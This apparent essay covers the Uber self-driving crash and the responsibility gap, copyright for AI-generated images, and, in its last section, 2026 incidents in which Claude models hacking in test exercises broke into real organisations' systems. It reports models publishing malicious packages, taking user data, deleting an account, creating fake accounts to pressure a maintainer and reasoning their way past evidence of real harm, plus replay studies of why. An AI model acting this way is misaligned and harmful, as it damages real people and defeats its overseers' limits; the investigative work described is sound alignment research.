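The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, because the software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a marked crossing either. To predict that such a pedestrian would cross, it had to rely on their measured movement and keep classifying them as a pedestrian.

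At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have helped.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. They also limited how quickly the braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software held off braking for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

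After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow down gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was moving at 39 miles per hour, and braked afterwards.

Even without the delay, the car could not have reached full braking before impact. Its braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its limit of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Uber later raised the rate of increase from 5 to 20, which shortens the time to 0.35 seconds.

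The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but a British research centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the system avoided a collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

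### The operator, the company and the courts

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

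It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to guard against their complacency. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they tend to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

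The agency does not assign legal blame. An Arizona prosecutor, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the show. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

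### The responsibility gap

A guilty plea shows that a court can find someone to punish, but not that the blame is fair. In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is fairly to blame for what a learning machine does. The argument is roughly:

1. People are fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
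2. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict or prevent some of the things it does.
3. Nobody is therefore fairly responsible for those things.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. An ordinary lift does not raise this problem, because its manual describes how it will behave, and the owner accepts responsibility by using the lift as described.

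Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession, because it means people who cannot foresee a particular failure may still be to blame for exposing others to the risk. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It does this for a reason, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. Because he also thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

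Others reply that someone can be made responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. These proposals would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but accepting responsibility for a weapon's mistakes does not enable a general to prevent them.

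Sparrow's weapon also has something like beliefs, desires and values of its own and can revise them, so it is far more autonomous than Uber's car. He starts from the machine's autonomy and concludes that people are not responsible. The control argument goes in the other direction, from people's lack of control to the machine's autonomy. Sparrow's view gives little support to that inference, because he says mere randomness would not make a machine autonomous.

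### What was learned and what people decided

Matthias thinks neural networks widen the gap because people cannot inspect the information stored in them. His argument could apply to only one part of what went wrong at Tempe.

| What went wrong | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Herzberg's class kept changing | Probably a trained classifier |
| The software dropped her earlier positions | A rule that engineers wrote |
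| Pedestrians away from a crossing had no assigned goal | A rule that engineers wrote |
| The software delayed braking, and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | Rules that engineers wrote |
| The factory braking system was off | A decision by Uber, with Volvo's help |
| Only one person was watching | A decision by Uber's managers |

Classifiers of this kind usually learn from examples, and the investigators recorded this one's outputs but did not explain why they changed. Everything else in the table can be understood. Wheeler, who relied on the preliminary findings, presents the crash mainly as a problem with how the software categorised what it detected. The final findings show that the rules for handling uncertain categories also mattered.

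After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. It also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the new rules contributed. But engineers could recognize that the old rules were dangerous and replace them without knowing why the classifier had changed its output.

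### Prediction, explanation and control

The control argument can seem stronger than it is because people easily confuse predicting, explaining and controlling. Someone can do any one of these without the other two. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from the intervals between earlier ones, without knowing what caused them or being able to stop them. Geologists can explain an earthquake by the slipping of a fault, but they can't predict the day it will happen or prevent it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop a learner's car without knowing what the learner will do next or why.

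Vasquez's position was similar to the instructor's. She needed to watch the road and brake in time, which didn't require predicting the software's next classification or understanding how it worked.

Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classes that the software gave Herzberg, but the general risk was much easier to foresee. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside marked crossings, and Uber trained them to expect this. Blame usually requires foreseeing only the general risk. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame for the result even if they could not have known which child would pick it up.

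The second premise of Matthias's argument is therefore true of the details of the crash but not of the risk that led to it. Also, unlike his lift, the car apparently ran a fixed version of the software, shared by the rest of the fleet, so it had not changed its own rules since Uber put it on the road.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control that can be met without anyone predicting or steering each action.

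The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what the machine can do, and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

The Uber system failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is a reason to slow down wherever she crosses, but the software did not respond reliably to that reason away from a marked crossing. It did respond to other reasons, such as the sensible aim of avoiding sudden stops, which was why it delayed braking. But the design gave that aim too much weight compared with the danger of hitting someone.

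It is less clear whether tracing succeeded. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and she knew that her job was to intervene. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, and relied on her to do it alone. People at Uber had chosen the braking rules, disabled the factory system and reduced the crew. However, the company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. Perhaps nobody there understood how dangerous these choices were together. If so, tracing failed because of how Uber organised its work, and better interpretability research would not have fixed that.

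A lack of control does not always excuse people. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars at the moment of a crash, but they are to blame for driving drunk. Similarly, people can be to blame for putting a car on the road without meaningful control over it.

Some gaps might remain, because a company could take every reasonable precaution and still have a rare failure that kills someone. Matthias mentions a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, through no fault of its operator. In such cases nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost, for instance through insurance. This is harder to accept when someone dies, but compensation does not require anyone to be at fault.

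### When nobody can intervene

Opacity is more dangerous when people cannot step in. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a program that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. A human who has to decide what to do next can look at the video, see that the person has no weapon, and ignore the warning. If the same program is part of a weapon that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat, the mistake can kill someone. The weapon may also be out of radio range, so nobody can call off the attack.

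A simple formula shows how the two problems combine:

wrongful attacks = (mistaken identifications) × (share of mistakes that nobody stops)

Suppose a program makes 100 mistaken identifications. If reviewers catch 90% of them, 10 lead to attacks. Without reviewers, all 100 do. The remaining option is to reduce the number of mistakes, for example by not using the weapon in conditions that cause them. Opacity makes this difficult because commanders may not know what those conditions are.

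Reviewers help only if they can intervene in practice. Wood and Rebera point out that reviewers may not have enough time or understanding, or may trust the machine too much. At Tempe, Vasquez could take over at any time, but the alarm gave her only a fifth of a second's warning. Military reviewers may have similar problems. Sparrow expects armies to eventually remove human reviewers, because battles are getting faster and a person slows the weapon down.

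Wood and Rebera recommend training soldiers' practical judgement about when and how to use opaque systems. Such training could help a commander decide whether to launch a weapon, but it can do little about a mistake the weapon makes after the commander can no longer intervene.

### Losing control does not make a machine self-governing

The control argument is partly right about operational autonomy, because a weapon that nobody can call back has more of it than a car whose operator is watching the road. According to Wheeler, if a car has to consult a person before it acts, it isn't really autonomous and people lose much of the benefit, but if it acts without asking, they take on the risks of its mistakes.

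People can lose control of something without it becoming autonomous. If the brakes of a parked lorry fail and it rolls down a hill, nobody controls it, but it does not govern itself. Unlike the lorry, Uber's software steered, changed lanes and stopped at traffic lights. It had operational autonomy because Uber had given it those tasks, not because its classifications were hard to explain.

In the last second before the crash, people had very little control over the car. The software also had little control by then, since its plan to steer around Herzberg had failed and its rules prevented it from braking. Like AlphaGo, it lacked full autonomy because it could not reconsider its goals.

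Unpredictability and lack of correction are therefore good reasons to worry about a system. They can increase its operational autonomy when it is already carrying out a task, but they are not enough to make it autonomous.

### Does talk of autonomy hide the people involved?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio are sceptical of calling machines autonomous at all. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they argue that the word leads people to attribute something like human autonomy to machines and to overlook the people who make decisions at every stage of design and use. They call this "sociotechnical blindness". "The car failed to recognise a pedestrian" accurately describes the Tempe crash but leaves out most of the decisions in the table above.

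Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, defend describing AI systems as having agency. They use the word for systems that, among other things, pursue goals without detailed instructions and affect the world without a person in between. They say that recognising this agency helps people anticipate harm, because it draws attention to their lack of full control over such systems, and that it does not remove or shift human responsibility. On this view, the more independently Uber expected its software to act, the more reason it had to keep a second operator.

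Both could be right, since a word can be accurate and still mislead people. Experiments can help determine whether it does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about 160 people in the UK and the US to read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts to get money. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the AI to make money, and it chooses the method. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal. Participants then rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

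| Who made the choices | How far each caused the harm (AI, user) | How much each is to blame (AI, user) |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62, 82 | 47, 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80, 51 | 74, 50 |
| AI chose both | 78, 48 | 73, 49 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference between the first version and the others to the AI's autonomy. However, the user orders a crime in the first version and is innocent in the second, which could also explain why participants blamed the user less in the second. The user is innocent in both the second and third versions, and the AI is much more autonomous in the third, but the ratings hardly change. Participants seem to have cared much more about who chose the crime than about whether the AI had a goal of its own.

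In further experiments, participants judged a human more causal than an AI that did the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, they judged the developer highly causal and the user less so, but did not reduce the AI's share. This gives some support to Johnson and Verdicchio, because it suggests that people's judgements depend on which humans a story mentions. But the stories were about deliberate theft, and people may judge accidents such as the Tempe crash differently.

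## Copyright in machine-made images: when a user does not control the output

Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a work, so when users do not control how a picture turns out, courts and officials need to decide who, if anyone, deserves credit as its author.

### From noise to a picture

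Many image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers take a captioned picture, add random noise that looks like television static, and train a network to predict the original from the noisy version and the caption. They repeat this with a huge number of pictures and different amounts of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise alone. The network predicts a picture from the noise and the user's prompt. The program changes the noise part of the way towards that prediction, and the network predicts again from the slightly clearer result.

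An invented example with one-pixel pictures shows how the noise affects the outcome. Suppose half the owls in the training data are white, with a value of +1, and half are black, with a value of −1. The best guess and the next value are then

guess = tanh(value ÷ noise level²)
next value = guess + (next noise level ÷ current noise level) × (value − guess)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. A user asks for an owl, and the random starting value happens to be 0.90.

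| Noise level | Value | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0 | **1.00** | |

The result is a white owl. If the starting value had been −0.90, every number in the last two columns would have been negative, and the same prompt would have produced a black owl. Asking for a white owl would have settled the colour, but a prompt for a real picture leaves many more choices open. If a picture involves 30 independent yes-or-no choices and the prompt settles 15, 2^15 = 32,768 different pictures still fit the prompt.

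Midjourney lets users fix the starting noise by entering a number called a seed. The same seed and prompt then give nearly identical pictures. A user who has run the program once can therefore predict what the same inputs will produce, but still has not chosen the details of the picture.

### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) explains how the agency applies existing law to AI. U.S. copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. According to the Supreme Court, the author is generally the person who turns an idea into a "fixed, tangible expression". Someone who commissions a painting and describes what it should look like is not its author.

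The US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology available in January 2025, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. It treats a prompt as a set of instructions and leaves open that future systems may follow instructions closely enough to change this conclusion.

To illustrate the problem, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also covered the weather, lighting and style. The picture contained the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt requested. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system supplied them, along with a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

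In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not help a user claim copyright, because the result of each attempt is still left to chance and effort does not earn copyright. Choosing the best result does not help either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to walking into a shop with the idea of an elephant at sunset and finding a painting that fits, which does not make the customer its painter.

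Other commenters disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as an output's author if their prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception.

The Office uses the opacity of AI models as a supporting argument. It notes that even experts have a limited ability to understand or predict what a model will do, and cites the first paper on adversarial examples and Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders. Several commenters added that neither users nor developers can generally explain why a system includes one element and leaves out another. By contrast, someone who hires a human artist can oversee and understand the artist's contribution.

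But the Office also states that what matters is how much control the person has, not how predictable the outcome is. Users' ignorance is therefore evidence about control, because people who don't know how a word will affect the picture will find it hard to use that word to get a particular detail. This evidence is not conclusive, since people control many machines they don't understand.

### Thaler: naming the machine as the author

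Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* without claiming to have made the picture himself. He named his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author and described the work as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The Copyright Office refused the application, and Thaler sued.

In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against Thaler. Judge Patricia Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, wrote that the Copyright Act requires a human author. For example, the Act makes copyright last for the author's life plus 70 years and gives some rights to the author's widow, widower or children, rules that make little sense for a machine.

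Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had made the machine, but the court held that he had waived this argument by the time of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The court therefore did not decide whether a person could have been the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that the court also said that requiring a human author does not prevent people from copyrighting works they make with AI.

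The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal left the appeal ruling in place without deciding whether it was correct.

### Allen: at least 624 prompts

Jason Allen claims that he, not Midjourney, is the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair in 2022. According to the Copyright Office's brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four pictures each time. He chose one, asked for variations on it, picked his favourite, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

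The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused, so the Office rejected the application. He also declined to reveal his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

Selecting from so many pictures may have given Allen some influence. Entering 624 prompts yields at least 2,496 pictures. If each of 11 independent features has an even chance of appearing, about one picture in 2,048 will have all of them, so 2,496 pictures should include roughly one. In the example with 30 choices, the prompt would settle 15 and selection another 11, leaving only four to chance. But a crowded opera scene involves far more than 30 choices. The Office's objection would also apply however many pictures Allen had to choose from, because it does not regard picking a finished picture as a way of making one.

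Allen sued in September 2024 and asked the court in August 2025 to overturn the refusal. The Office filed its brief in January 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, a web page that follows the case, listed no ruling as of the end of August 2026.

### Li v. Liu: the same kind of process, a different answer

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in favour of a plaintiff who had used a similar process (*Li v. Liu*, summarised in the Copyright Office's report). He had made a picture with Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts and then adjusting the result. The court found that he was the author because these choices reflected his own intellectual achievement and personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

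The Beijing court agreed with the Office that an author must be human, but disagreed about how much the user had contributed. If a computer generates a work that has no human author, Britain's 1988 copyright law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. It is unclear how this applies to today's generators.

| Case or law | What the person did | Is the person the author? | Is the machine the author? |
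|---|---|---|---|
| *Thaler* | Built the machine and named it as author | Not decided | No |
| *Allen* (the Office's view) | Prompts, selection, edits | Not of the generated picture; possibly of the edits | No |
| *Li v. Liu* | Prompts and adjustments | Yes | No |
| British law of 1988 | Made the arrangements | Yes, by legal rule | No |

India's copyright office did list an AI tool as a co-author in 2020, but issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later.

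### A picture can have no author

Under the US approach, a user who did not control a picture has a weaker claim to it, or none, but the machine does not gain the claim that the user lacks. If nobody else has contributed anything that copyright protects, the picture has no author and anyone may copy it. Similarly, in a responsibility gap, a lack of control may leave nobody to blame without making the machine guilty. The control argument leaves out this possibility because it depends on the assumption that control must pass to the machine when a person loses it.

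The legal decisions alone do not prove that machines lack autonomy, because something can be an agent without being an author in law. The court decided *Thaler* on the wording of a statute, and US courts have also refused to treat a monkey as the author of photographs it took, though monkeys plainly act for themselves.

In a comment that the Office cites, the International Trademark Association imagined a program that gives every pixel a random colour. Neither the user nor anything else controls the picture. Similarly, a US court held in 2011 that a wildflower garden in a Chicago park had no copyright, because it owed its form to natural forces.

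Image generators are a harder case, because the network systematically turns noise into something that looks like an owl. The Copyright Office describes some systems as making "expressive choices". A user who leaves the details to such a system gives it some operational autonomy over them. A stronger claim of autonomy would need evidence about the system itself, such as signs that it had formed an artistic aim and could revise it. That the user did not choose the owl's eye colour is no evidence of this, just as the lack of a human explanation for AlphaGo's move 37 does not make the move the machine's own.

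### Photographs and splashed paint

Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he points out that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. A wildlife photographer may leave a camera in a forest without knowing which animal will walk past. Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint onto canvas, could not control where every drop landed.

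The Copyright Office replies that these artists still controlled most of what makes their works distinctive. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and applied the paint with his own movements. The photographer chooses the camera's location, angle and exposure. Randomness does not rule out authorship if the person can constrain the process enough.

In its brief against Allen, the Office adds that photographers do not own everything in their pictures. In one case, a court found that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The Office was similarly offering Allen protection for his own contribution but not for the rest.

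Allen also relies on a 1951 decision in which a judge suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accident and copyright it. The Office answers that the slip would still be the engraver's own work, whereas Allen wants to adopt something he did not make. The distinction is fair, but the Office assumes that Midjourney is more like another artist than an engraving tool, which Allen disputes.

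A better test of control is what happens when a person changes one choice. If a photographer moves the camera to the left, the view changes predictably and the lighting stays the same. Changing one word of a Midjourney prompt without fixing the seed may change almost anything in the picture. The Office's brief includes twelve pictures from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green ceramic jug that looks like an owl, but the shape, shade and eyes differ. The prompt probably determined the features the pictures share, but it could not have determined the ones that vary.

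This test supports the Office on most of the details in a generated picture, but the difference is one of degree. An article in the National Law Review objects that many artists build small accidents into their finished work, much as a user refines a prompt. A casual snapshot on a phone with automatic focus and exposure may also involve less thought than 624 prompts. The Office can reply that copyright does not depend on thought or effort, but its position means that someone who takes a photo with little care may have a stronger claim than someone who refines a prompt at length.

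### Would understanding the generator help?

Suppose researchers understood Midjourney completely and could explain why it gave one owl amber eyes. They might trace the colour to the starting noise and to patterns in the training images. That would confirm that the user had not chosen the colour, which would strengthen the Copyright Office's case that users do not control the output.

Allen learned a good deal about how Midjourney behaved. His complaint, quoted in BluPrint, says he noted the effect of each word and its position, and learned when the system did not follow his instructions. But knowing that a program will not follow an instruction does not give the user a way to make it do so. The Office replies that he could only accept or reject each picture as a whole, and that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the next one.

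Users who have more control over an image can qualify for copyright, even if the network's calculations remain just as hard to explain. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and gave the drawing to an image generator with a prompt asking for a realistic version. The Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible in the result, which were the outline, the features of the face and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. It did not register the realistic skin, lighting and shadows that the system had added. The Office also says that tools for selecting and regenerating one region of a picture can give users enough control, depending on how they use them.

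Interpretability could still matter indirectly. Researchers can already steer language models by adjusting their neurons, and a similar method might let artists control details such as the colour of an owl's eyes. Using that control would strengthen an artist's claim to copyright, even if the artist did not understand how the method worked. Interpretability could also help a court find out whether a detail came from the prompt or from the noise.

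Some newer generators offer this kind of control without such a dial. In its brief, the Office notes that models released in early 2025 can edit a picture in response to plain English, and says that Allen's case does not concern these models. A user who asks such a model for amber eyes, and gets the same owl with amber eyes, has controlled the eye colour even if nobody can explain how the network changed it.

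## Claude's break-ins during security tests: judging what a model was trying to do

Whether a system has goals of its own matters most when it does harm that nobody asked for. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers while taking tests of their hacking skills. Investigators could read the models' written reasoning and rerun them from chosen points, and Anthropic could also study their activations. If people can work out what a language model was trying to do, they should be able to here, so the break-ins are a good test of the evidence argument.

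### Five incidents

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a secret called the flag. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in exercises built by the same outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were off limits. A configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

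| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked login to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Confused a real company with the fictional target of nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
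| An internal research model | Lost contact with its target, went looking for it and broke into a neighbouring system | It recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried and failed to end the task, then broke into another organisation's machine | It used up its allowance of tokens |

The fifth incident happened in July at AISI, where the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. iTnews reported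 in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the maintainer refused. AISI states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

### Three readings

One reading is that the models mistook their targets for part of the exercise and would have stopped if they had known otherwise. Another is that they pursued the assigned task recklessly, with little regard for harm to real people. The third, and the only one that would suggest full autonomy, is that a model had a goal of its own, such as gaining access to outside computers, and the exercise gave it an opportunity to pursue that goal.

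The readings predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Reading | If the model learns that its target is real | If the model is free to drop the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake about the setting | It stops | It may well drop it |
| Reckless pursuit of the task | It carries on | It may well drop it |
| A goal of its own | It carries on | It looks for another way to pursue the goal |

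Anthropic favoured the first reading when it disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It withdrew this judgement in September, explaining that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. AISI was more cautious from the start. Its researchers said in August that they were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

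### What the models wrote

At first sight, Mythos 5's written reasoning supports the view that it made a mistake. Anthropic found that the model described the results of 72% of its actions as part of a simulation and didn't address whether the results were real for another 27%. It clearly treated the results as signs of the real internet only three times. In one of those cases, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and so unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and continued.

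Anthropic also showed the same results, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it read it differently during the exercise. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which treated 31% of the evidence as real while deciding whether the internet was genuine. A separate copy of that model judged 66% of the evidence to be real.

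Part of this gap may be innocent. The copies had not seen the instructions telling the original model that it had no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation will sensibly interpret ambiguous evidence as part of it. But the evidence kept accumulating, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested its assumption. It also tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of a hacking exercise.

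Opus 4.7 made a different error. It wrote that the website it had found was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the name matched and the model could reach it.

The transcripts contain little support for the third reading. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempts to hide what the models had done. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, which would be strange if it wanted to get into other people's computers. The UK incident did involve deception, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes it as severe overreach and dishonesty, but the fake accounts served the assigned task. However, models can leave important influences out of their written reasoning, so a transcript that mentions no other goal cannot rule one out.

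### Replays with changed facts

A replay can show whether a model's stated reason affected what it did. Researchers take the record of a run up to a certain point, change something in it, and let the model continue with simulated tools so that it can't harm anyone outside the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

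The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 had only been mistaken about the maintainer, the clarifications should have stopped it, so the result favours recklessness. The order not to attack had a much larger effect, cutting the attack rate from 100% to 12%. The model therefore responded far more to a prohibition than to being told that a real person was at risk. This is also some evidence against the model having a goal of its own, since a model determined to attack for its own reasons would have had less reason to obey.

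Anthropic got a similar result when it replayed the other Mythos 5 incident with more signs that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%. Its rate of acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

Anthropic also tried a blunter change, inserting a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This restores some support for the interpretation that the model made a mistake, but it seems to conflict with AISI's result. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, before the model had committed to the upload, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a summary of an attack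 already under way.

Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how recently it had seen the reminder.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
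| No reminder | 0% |

A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken an instruction's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

Opus 4.7 responded more to information about what it was allowed to do than to evidence that the company was real. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing an established business. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it was allowed to do and was reckless in not checking.

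In the original run, the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, which suggests it had made an honest mistake. But it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up within four turns of losing its target every time. This is what we would expect under the first two readings, and it is hard to reconcile with the model using the exercise to pursue a separate goal.

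### Questions put to the models

Järviniemi and colleagues also interrupted the replays to ask the models what they were doing. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

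Mythos 5's answers to Anthropic also changed as the attack progressed. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence had not become weaker. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

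Järviniemi and colleagues examined models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. It also took dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although it was 2026. If the errors were random, some should have favored the conclusion that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument for it. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

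If they are right, the first two readings are both partly true. Mythos 5 may have reached a false conclusion about its targets because that conclusion allowed it to continue. People do this too. For example, a driver who is running late may decide that a yellow light has only just changed.
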